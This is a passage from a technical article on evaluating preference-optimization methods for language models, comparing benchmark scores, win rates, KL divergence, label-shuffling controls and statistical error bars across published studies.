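| SmolLM2 135M | MMPO | 34.4 / 61.9 | 34.1 / 68.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | DPO | 36.6 / 57.1 | 35.0 / 71.8 |
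| SmolLM2 360M | MMPO | 36.6 / 66.5 | 36.5 / 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO | 47.7 / 46.6 | 43.7 / 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMPO | 46.7 / 64.0 | 43.9 / 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 59.2 / 64.0 | 57.4 / 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMPO | 56.4 / 57.1 | 54.8 / 63.4 |

The reversal is clearest for the 1B Llama. DPO's best benchmark average is a point higher than MMPO's, so a researcher with only the benchmark scores would have chosen the DPO checkpoint. But that checkpoint's win rate is 46.6%, against 64.0% for MMPO. Since 46.6% is within the range of chance around 50%, the DPO checkpoint's answers seem no better than before training.

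A checkpoint with a lower win rate can also score higher on benchmarks than another checkpoint trained with the same method. For the 360M model, the DPO checkpoint with the best win rate had a benchmark average of 35.0. The DPO checkpoint with the best benchmark average scored 36.6, but its win rate was almost 15 points lower.

In each of the eight rows, the checkpoint with the best benchmark average was different from the one with the best win rate. Its win rate was between 0.5 and 14.7 points below the best, or 5.9 on average. The true gap is probably smaller, because the highest of many noisy win rates is partly due to luck. But if the two scores measured the same thing, the same checkpoint should have been best on both in at least some rows.

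The same table also contains counterexamples. MMPO leads on both measures at 135M, and DPO leads on both at 8B, whichever checkpoints one compares. For the 1B Llama, the reversal disappears when one compares the checkpoints with each method's best win rate, because MMPO then leads on both measures. So whether a paper reports a reversal can depend on the choice of checkpoints.

It is less clear why the 1B DPO model kept its benchmark score. The results table doesn't include the starting models' benchmark averages, so it can't show how much ability each checkpoint lost. The model may have barely changed, or it may have changed a lot without improving.

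DPO may also have had a poor learning rate. Najafi and Fyshe tuned it separately for each method and model. DPO used the same rate as MMPO on the 135M and 1B models, where it did badly, and a tenth of MMPO's rate on the other two, where its best win rates were 71.8% and 64.5%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, but it is still good evidence about benchmarks, because evaluators need to notice badly tuned runs and the benchmark average made this one look like the best.

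Accuracy on held-out preference pairs, the measure used for tuning, was also unreliable. It was highest at a β of 0.01 for every model, but with DPO at that setting, the 1B model's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% over the five passes.

### Reversals in other papers

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for ten versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The RePO method is a variant of SimPO that ignores a pair of answers once the model separates them by a fixed margin. The table lists the versions by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and gives their average over the six leaderboard tests, with and without GSM8K.

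| Method | Win rate | Six tests | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| CPO | 29.6 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| R-DPO | 40.3 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 67.5 | 67.7 |

Among the eight older methods, the rank correlation between win rate and the six-test average is −0.88. Choosing one of them by its average would mean picking CPO, which has the second-lowest win rate. The original model also has a higher average than five of the eight. RePO is an exception, with the highest win rate and the highest average.

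This reversal comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, the correlation changes from −0.88 to 0.69, and the methods with high win rates mostly have high averages too. The GSM8K scores include the large drop for R-DPO reported in the SimPO study, and it is unclear how much of such drops is a real loss of mathematical ability. The average would have misled a reader whether or not the loss was real, but these results don't establish that the models had to lose ability in order to learn the preferences.

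Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison using a stronger reward model to label the training answers. All eight older methods then scored above the starting model on the six tests, and the correlation with win rate was 0.51. The reversal disappeared along with the tax, as we would expect from the argument. A difference in training or scoring may have contributed as well as the better labels, because Wu and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 71.3 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues had reported 55.7 in what appears to be the same setting.

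In the results from Pang and colleagues on Mistral 7B, KTO averaged 59.7 on the six tests, well above DPO's 56.8, but did worse than DPO on all three chat benchmarks. Its average grade on MT-Bench was 4.56, hardly better than the starting model's 4.53. KTO had clearly changed the model, though, since the TruthfulQA score rose from 42.9 to 56.5, which accounts for more than half of the rise in the six-test average. So a method can also score higher despite learning preferences less well, because its training happens to suit one of the tests.

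Other results favor the same method on both benchmarks and win rates. On Llama 3 8B, Pang and colleagues' method had the best benchmark average and the best win rate on AlpacaEval 2, although DPO beat it on Arena-Hard. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method had higher win rates than DPO and SimPO, with equal or better results on other tasks. Reversals are common enough to check for, but a high benchmark score is not by itself a reason to suspect that a model learned little.

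### When to expect a reversal

A reversal like the one at the start of this section requires a real tax and two models that have moved different distances from the reference model. The tax depends on whether the preferences and the benchmark favor the same answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes the case where the KL penalty is weak, so training concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. Performance on a second goal then falls short of its best possible level unless the same answers are best for both goals. For example, if labelers always rank the most accurate answer first, training does not reduce accuracy.

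When reward and accuracy only partly agree, a benchmark score can rise and then fall as training gets heavier. Suppose the reference model writes three answers equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and accuracies of 50%, 90% and 60%. Its average accuracy is 66.7%. Ideal training with β at 2 raises that to about 67.4%. With β at 0.1, ideal training makes the model write the third answer nearly always, and accuracy falls to 60%. Light training (β = 2) could therefore score higher than both no training and heavy training (β = 0.1). Lin and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in common-sense scores as their proxy reward increased.

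Even when preference optimization lowers benchmark scores, a reversal is unlikely if one method learns more for the same amount of change to the model, since it can have both the higher win rate and the smaller drop in scores. A reversal is more likely between two settings of one method, or between a carefully tuned method and one left at a cautious default.

### Comparing models fairly

The easiest safeguard is to include the model from before preference training in every table of results. If a trained model has almost the same benchmark scores as the original and a win rate near 50% against it, training probably changed very little. In the Mistral results from Pang and colleagues, the original model has the highest MMLU score, 59.77. KTO's 59.73 therefore shows that the model kept its knowledge, but not that it learned preferences.

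Researchers can learn more by training at several values of β, saving checkpoints along the way, and plotting each checkpoint's gain in win rate against its change in benchmark score. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses this kind of plot for six checkpoints each of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, although the tax it measures is the effect on values that training did not target. Each method should get a similar number of runs, because trying more settings gives a method more chances at a lucky result.

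A model can be on the frontier without having learned the preferences. If every trained model has lost some ability, the original model is on the frontier because no other model beats its benchmark score. The 1B DPO checkpoint with the 46.6% win rate would also be on the frontier in a plot of only the four checkpoints listed for that model. A researcher therefore needs to decide how large a gain in preference is worth having before checking which models kept the most ability.

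The sweep should measure the gain with win rates, or with gold rewards where these exist, because the margin that DPO software reports during training can be misleading. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7B models with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. On Llama 2, this margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the score on a few logic questions, which makes it look as if weaker preference learning scored higher.

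But the logic score comes from only three questions, and the reported margin normally includes β as a factor. If it does here, margins at different values of β aren't comparable. For Mistral, the margin rose from 1.4 at the lowest β to 8.3 at the highest. Dividing by β gives 2,800 and 83, so the model with the larger reported margin would have separated the preferred and rejected answers much less. Pollanen also describes a higher β as stronger pressure to align, though it usually does the opposite, keeping the model closer to the reference model.

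### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

Two methods can look different only because they were trained to different KL divergences from the untouched model. Suppose methods A and B both lose half a benchmark point at a KL of 5 and two points at a KL of 20. Against the untouched model, A's win rate is 58% at a KL of 5 and 66% at 20, while B's is 55% and 60%. If a paper reports A at 20 and B at 5, B will seem to preserve ability better, but at equal KL their losses are identical and A has the higher win rate.

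A researcher can sample answers from each checkpoint on the same new prompts, estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model, and compare checkpoints with similar values. Matching checkpoints by β doesn't work, because β means different things in different methods. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, researchers already tend to measure progress by the reward at a fixed KL divergence. When a reward model is available, about 1,000 answers per prompt from the reference model are enough to estimate the theoretical limit on reward at each KL divergence, though the estimate needs more answers when β is low.

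Even at equal KL, one method may have optimized harder than the other, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. KL measured on chat prompts may also miss changes in how the model answers exam questions. Comparing both KL and benchmark scores at several distances makes it easier to see whether a conclusion depends on one convenient choice of distance.

### Choosing a checkpoint

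Benchmark scores should never be the only basis for choosing a checkpoint, because they favor runs that stopped early or set β too high. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable benchmark loss in advance, then choose the checkpoint with the highest win rate among those within that limit. In the three-checkpoint example, a limit of three points excludes the β = 0.1 checkpoint, which loses five, and the rule selects the β = 1 checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy alone would have selected the β = 10 checkpoint and given up nearly all of the improvement in win rate. The final win rate should be measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, because the best of many checkpoints usually looks a little better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

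## Explaining a rise in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores often rise after preference optimization, but the preferences are only one possible cause. The training prompts may have included mathematics, the loss may have had a term for imitating good answers, or the model may have learned a tidier answer format. Training may also bring out abilities the model already had, or help it recall test questions that appeared in its original training text.

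### What the preference pairs contain

The simplest cause of a rise is that the preference data covers the same subject as the benchmark. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO on pairs of mathematics solutions raised GSM8K scores by about 2.3 to 3.8 points in three families of small models when a verifier helped choose the rejected solutions. With randomly chosen pairs, GSM8K scores rose only slightly, and scores on MATH, a harder test, fell by about a point. Some annotators favor correct solutions, and if the labels do too, such a rise can reflect learned preferences. It is harder to tell whether a rise reflects learned preferences when the dataset is general.

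In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores to rank five public preference datasets. They ran DPO on eight models with the same training settings throughout, then averaged each model's scores on 14 tests, twelve from the two Open LLM Leaderboard suites and two on programming. The table shows some results for an 8B version of Llama 3.1. The ORPO mix is a dataset that shares its name with the training method.

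| Preference dataset | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | ARC | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 76.2 | 12.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| TuluDPO | 79.5 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| ORPO mix | 82.0 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 18.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer | 76.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 50.2 |

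TuluDPO had the highest average of the five on all eight models. This answers the question Djuhera and colleagues set out to answer, since they describe preference tuning as a way to improve skills such as instruction following, mathematics and code. Benchmarks are a fair test of a dataset built to improve reasoning, and holding the training settings fixed makes the comparison more useful than comparing scores from separate papers.

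The ranking is much weaker evidence about the preferences in each dataset. Scores depend partly on the subjects of the prompts. The ORPO mix has the largest share of mathematics, at 29%, and produced the highest GSM8K score on both main models. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming, raised Llama's HumanEval score by almost 13 points and lowered its ARC score by almost 10. Dataset size may also affect scores, since TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and the ORPO mix has about 40,000.

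The quality of the labels doesn't explain the order either. An independent reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets. It agreed more often with those in Code-Preference-Pairs, yet Llama's average score was lowest after training on that dataset. A model could learn the dataset's preferences perfectly and still score lowest, because only two of the 14 tests involve programming.

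Djuhera and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that preference alignment is "most effectively instilled" through factual questions, mathematics and code. Their tests mostly cover those subjects, so a dataset that taught a model to be tactful or to admit uncertainty would have had little chance to score well. The main results also include no win rates or accuracy on held-out preference pairs, so they can't show which model best learned its dataset's preferences.

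They also built a new dataset, UltraMix, by selecting pairs from the other five. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking. Llama averaged 54.2 with this version, compared with 54.0 with TuluDPO. After seeing that it lagged on programming, MATH and instruction following, they added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, which raised the average to 55.4. They then added 3,000 pairs with requests for information or reasoning, which raised it to 56.0.

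UltraMix is a good dataset by the standard its developers chose, and it is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. But they used the test results to decide what to add, so the final scores on those tests may be slightly inflated. The changes also affected prompt quality, labels and subjects at the same time. Retraining on UltraMix with shuffled labels would show how much of the six-point gain over the SFT model depended on the preferences.

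### Imitating good answers

A supervised term in the loss can also raise a score. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, used three answers to each prompt. Their method, TPO, trains the model to imitate the best answer, called the gold answer, and to learn a preference between the other two. TPO starts from the pretrained model, whereas the DPO models in their comparison had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the gold answers.

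With 5,000 training examples, TPO scored 51.9 on GSM8K and 65.3 on MMLU, against 32.9 and 59.2 for DPO. It seems unlikely that 5,000 chat examples taught the model enough to gain six points on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. DPO started from an SFT model that scored 59.0 on MMLU, so it hardly changed that score. More likely, the separate SFT stage damaged the pretrained model and TPO avoided the damage. The pretrained model's scores would show whether this is right, but the results don't include them.

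In a comparison like this, the starting model and the imitation term may both contribute to the higher score. Training the same starting model with the imitation term alone would show what the preference term added.

### Answer format

A score can also rise because the scoring code finds more of the model's correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the answer extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to end with a clearly marked result, a model can learn to do the same and score higher without solving more problems. The checks for a format-related fall, such as using a second answer parser, work equally well for a rise.

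Benchmark scores also depend on how the questions are formatted. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that wrapping questions in the official chat template greatly lowered the mathematics scores of Qwen 2.5 base models, which had never been trained on that template. Reinforcement learning then appeared to produce a large gain, but much of it only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it had already reached without the template. Researchers should therefore test the starting model in the format that suits it best before claiming an improvement.

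### When random rewards raise the score

An experiment with a related kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a stronger reason for caution. In RLVR, a model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random instead, whether or not the solutions were correct.

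Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a newer mathematics competition.

Whatever caused the gain, the rewards can't have taught the model which solutions were correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a short proof. Let $R$ be the reward, $C$ whether the solution is correct, $X$ the problem and $H$ everything that has happened in training so far. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

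$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Yet someone who saw only the 21-point rise would probably have concluded that the rewards were good.

The experiment shows that a large benchmark gain can follow training whose feedback contains no information about quality. It doesn't show that DPO with random labels would raise scores, because RLVR, unlike preference optimization, uses an answer key and trains on solutions that the model has just written.

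### Four explanations for the gain

As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is clipping, a rule that limits how much a training update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit on an increase is 20%. A token with a probability of 50% hits the limit at 60%, but a token with a probability of 85% would hit it at 102%, which is impossible. Clipping therefore never limits increases in the probability of the most likely tokens, so training with random rewards may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes solving problems by writing code, which works well for that model.

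Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. When clipping was on, it affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the ordinary signal from random rewards should mostly average out over time, while a small bias can accumulate.

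A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training text. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released later, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word.

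Contamination alone can't explain the rise, because the model had already seen the questions before training. The claim is that random rewards made the memorized answers easier to retrieve. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports a version of this claim and traces the memorized shortcuts to particular layers of the model. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

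Chen and colleagues favor a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong. A version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, although it collapsed soon afterward. It also improved with clipping. They use this result to argue that contamination isn't the cause. But they also say that both the base model and the teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the argument considerably.

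Their theory has a gap as well. If $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group are correct, random rewards lose on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the signal that would have favored the correct solutions. With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. So a strong model loses less. But the formula also gives the full strength of the signal from correct rewards, which means that random rewards leave none of it on average. This may explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

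In the newest explanation, Mao and colleagues think training can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. They trained OLMo 2 7B from many saved points in its development and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems. Starting from the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. Starting from shortly into the next stage, which used more carefully chosen text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points, a gain that memorized questions can't explain because the test problems were new.

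In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. One model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model evidently improved without training on any real problems, which suggests that training mainly changed how it approached such tasks. Mao and colleagues accept that it may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

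The gains are erratic, though. Only four of the eight random-reward runs behind the 26.8-point average gain produced large improvements. Across 12 checkpoints in the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain. Reporting the best run also overstates the benefit of random rewards, because identifying it requires an answer key.

These explanations are compatible. Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, given how many of the questions it could complete, but the OLMo results show that random rewards can sometimes raise scores without it. Both causes could also affect preference optimization, especially since MMLU and GSM8K date from 2020 and 2021 and most current models were trained on later text. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the model, and including a run with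 random rewards.

### Shuffling the labels

Repeating preference optimization with shuffled labels tests whether the labels caused a benchmark gain. The prompts, answers, β and number of steps stay the same, but the answer labeled as preferred in each pair is chosen at random. If the gain remains, the original labels did not cause it.

The DPO loss shows why this works. At the start of training, the update for one pair is proportional to

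$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the sign. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) swaps the labels of each pair with probability $p$, and under that treatment the average first update is $1-2p$ times what it would be with the original labels. At $p=0.5$ it is zero. At $p=1$ it is just as strong as before but points the other way.

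A supervised term doesn't cancel in the same way. If the loss also trains the model to imitate whichever answer is labeled "preferred", shuffling the labels makes it imitate both answers equally often. Any gain from the subject matter or format of the answers can therefore remain after shuffling, and the control should detect this gain. Later in training, the DPO updates no longer cancel exactly either, because their size depends on what the model has already learned.

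Suppose a model scores 70 on GSM8K before training, 76 after training with the original labels and 75 with shuffled ones. The labels account for only about one of the six points. If the shuffled run had stayed at 70, the labels would account for the whole gain. Even that would not show that the model had learned everything the labelers wanted, because the gain might come entirely from pairs in which they preferred the correct answer.

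Both versions need several runs with different random seeds, since a single run with shuffled labels could score well by chance. The researcher also has to use the same rule to choose checkpoints in both.

### Reversing the labels

Reversed labels are a stronger treatment, but their results are harder to interpret. They contain as much information as the original labels, so they train the model toward the answers that labelers rejected. If the score then collapses, we can't tell from that how much of the original gain came from the labels.

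In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, correct labels raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points and reversed labels lowered it by 0.7. When both changes are this small, their average roughly estimates the effect of shuffled labels. Shuffled labels would therefore probably have left the benchmark average about where it started, so the small gain probably depended on the labels.

Saeidi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they swapped half and then all of the labels in 40,000 UltraFeedback examples. DPO got worse as the share of wrong labels grew, and with every label reversed, its GSM8K score fell to zero, compared with 39.2 for the starting model. The effect may have been larger than in Geng and colleagues' study because UltraFeedback's answers came from many models of varying quality, so reversed labels could push a model toward some very poor writing.

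TPO's scores also fell, but they remained acceptable even with every label reversed, because the gold answers it imitates stayed clean. A researcher who saw only these scores might not have guessed that all the preference labels were wrong. The same benchmarks did reveal the problem for DPO, but its score of zero on GSM8K indicates a broken model. It is not evidence that GSM8K can detect smaller differences in how well a model has learned preferences.

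Win rates do change when a smaller share of the labels is reversed. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used them to train a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model with DPO. A reward model then compared the resulting models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of models trained on the original labels. The middle column gives the strength of the average first update, $1-2p$, where $p$ is the fraction of labels reversed.

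| Labels reversed | Strength of first update | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 45.9 |
| 20% | 60% | 41.7 |
| 30% | 40% | 34.5 |

The win rate falls at every step, as a measure of preference learning should, and the standard deviation across three training runs was at most 1.8 points. But the opponent was always a DPO model trained on the original labels, so the figures don't show whether the model with 30% reversed labels was still better than before training.

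Two other methods in the same experiment kept win rates of about 53% to 55% at every level of label noise. Both use the model's own judgments to identify labels that are probably wrong, which can work as long as most of the labels are right. Their steady win rates don't show a flaw in the measure, because these models evidently did learn the original preferences. But with such methods, the control needs completely shuffled labels, so that there is no correct majority to recover.

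Few studies report both benchmark scores and win rates under the same treatment. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports MMLU scores, GSM8K scores and win rates for DPO, but it filters out doubtful labels instead of adding wrong ones. Saeidi and colleagues tested their models on both Arena-Hard and GSM8K, but DPO's win rate was only 5.3% with the original labels, so it could not fall much further. The models that Luo and colleagues trained would make a better test because their win rates span 15 points. Running MMLU and GSM8K on them would show whether the benchmark scores fall too.

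## Comparing two methods from a full table of results

Suppose a paper introduces two preference optimization methods, A and B. The researchers trained the same 8B SFT model once with each method on the same 60,000 preference pairs, then repeated method B with shuffled labels. The results below are invented but realistic. Held-out accuracy is implicit reward accuracy on 2,000 unused pairs. For the win rate, a judge model compared each model's answers with the reference model's on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. All values except KL divergence are percentages.

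| Model | Held-out accuracy | Win rate | KL divergence | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 63.0 | 52.0 |
| Method A | 71.5 | 66.0 | 18 | 62.8 | 49.4 |
| Method B | 64.0 | 57.5 | 6 | 63.3 | 54.1 |
| Method B, shuffled labels | 50.6 | 51.0 | 3 | 63.2 | 53.6 |

Averaging the two benchmarks gives 58.7 for B, 58.4 for the shuffled-label run, 57.5 for the reference model and 56.1 for A. This ranks the shuffled-label run above A, even though the judge liked A's answers best. But some of these differences are too small to mean anything, so the reader first needs to know how much of each could be due to chance.

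### How large a difference has to be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval. The error is largest when $s$ is 50%, which the table assumes. The last column gives the gap needed between two models when a reader has only their total scores. It is wider because both scores contain error. All figures are in percentage points.

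| Test | Questions | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

A win rate against the reference model only has to differ from 50% by about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, because the 50% baseline is fixed by definition and has no sampling error.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the formula gives.

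Comparing two models question by question usually gives a much more precise result than comparing their totals. Method B solved 714 of the 1319 GSM8K problems and the reference model solved 686, a gain of 2.1 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of that gain is 1.9 points, so the gain looks like noise. But the two models are closely related, and on most problems they are both right or both wrong. Suppose B alone solved 104 problems and the reference model alone solved 76. Only these 180 problems affect the difference, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{180}/1319$, or 1.0 points. The gain is now just large enough to distinguish from chance.

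Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many tests pairing two models' results by question reduces the standard error of their difference by about 30%, to roughly that of a single model's score. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it further, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the difference between two typical models has to be 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with it, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Outsiders can do these calculations only if the paper reporting the comparison releases its results for each question.

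### Variation between training runs

The paired test shows that this one model trained with method B solves more problems than the reference model. Showing that method B tends to produce such models also requires accounting for random variation in training, such as the order of the data.

The size of this effect varies a lot. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three training runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found 0.2 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, although the 2.0 figure comes from just two runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with a new random seed moved scores about twice as much as sampling error would suggest.

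Even a reported variation of zero can be a mistake. Li found that the training software had ignored the seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs produced identical models. The choice of checkpoint also adds noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC scores varied within a 1.7-point range across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model's original training.

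If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the standard error of B's gain on GSM8K becomes $\sqrt{1.0^2+1.5^2}=1.8$ points, so the 2.1-point gain is no longer convincing. Training B five times would reduce the training part of the error from 1.5 to 0.7 points.

Four models form six pairs, and a reader who checks every pair on every test will probably find a "significant" difference somewhere by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing results by question.

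### The verdict from each column

The shuffled-label run's held-out accuracy is within the margin of error of 50%, as expected. Both real runs learned from their labels, and A's lead of 7.5 points is about five times its sampling error. If a separate reward model trained on the same pairs reaches 75%, A has learned most of what could be learned from them. A predicts the labelers' choices better than B does, but held-out accuracy doesn't measure whether A's own answers improved.

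The win rates show that A and B both succeeded, at least as measured by the judge model. Both are well above 50%, while the shuffled-label run is not. A leads B by 8.5 points. If win rates vary between training runs by 1.8 points, the largest figure in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the standard error of that lead is about 3.5 points, so the lead is probably real. It could still come from longer answers, since judge models tend to favor length, so answer lengths are worth checking.

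The KL column measures distance from the reference model, not quality. A moved much further than B, so B might catch up if the researchers trained it to an equal KL.

Every MMLU score is within 0.3 points of the reference model's. These scores are evidence that none of the runs did much damage to the model's knowledge of exam subjects, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

On GSM8K, the shuffled-label run gained 1.6 points and B gained 2.1, so even if B's gain is real, the labels probably caused little of it. A's score fell by 2.6 points, which is about 1.4 standard errors once training variation is included. That drop may be an alignment tax, but we would need more runs to tell.

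Together, the columns show that the model trained with method A learned the preferences better than the model trained with method B, though training with A may have reduced mathematical ability. They don't yet show that A is the better method, because the researchers may have tuned A more carefully than B.

### How much of a lead survives equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods under similar conditions. Every method started from the same SFT model and was run with at least six values of β, usually with several learning rates.

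Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with ORPO show how much the training setup can matter. Llama 3.1 8B trained with ORPO in its usual single stage had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% with DPO. When they gave ORPO a separate SFT stage, as DPO has, and removed its imitation term, the win rate rose to 24.1%. These changes eliminated a deficit about as large as B's without altering how ORPO compares the two answers.

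They then compared all eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using more data for the SFT stage. The SFT model's win rate was 10.3%. The table gives each method's win rate at its best setting and its average win rate over its three best settings.

| Method | Type of loss | Best setting | Average of best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 |
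| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 |

The top four methods are within 1.5 points of each other, and each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Their order also depends on how many settings are counted. ORPO ranks first of the four by its best setting but last by its best three, so a paper that reported only the best settings could have named it the winner.

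The remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. On average, the pairwise methods scored 5.1 points higher. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, which would happen by chance 1.4% of the time.

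Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one, so pointwise training also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each prompt. This adjustment doesn't help the model tell the answers apart. Experiments with tiny neural networks fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis for language models.

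The advantage of pairwise losses also appeared on Mistral 7B, but not on Llama 3.2 3B, where all eight methods had win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%. The tuning wasn't perfectly equal, since SimPO got only one learning rate on the 8B model. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same benchmark on which they reported results, so the highest scores are probably a little inflated.

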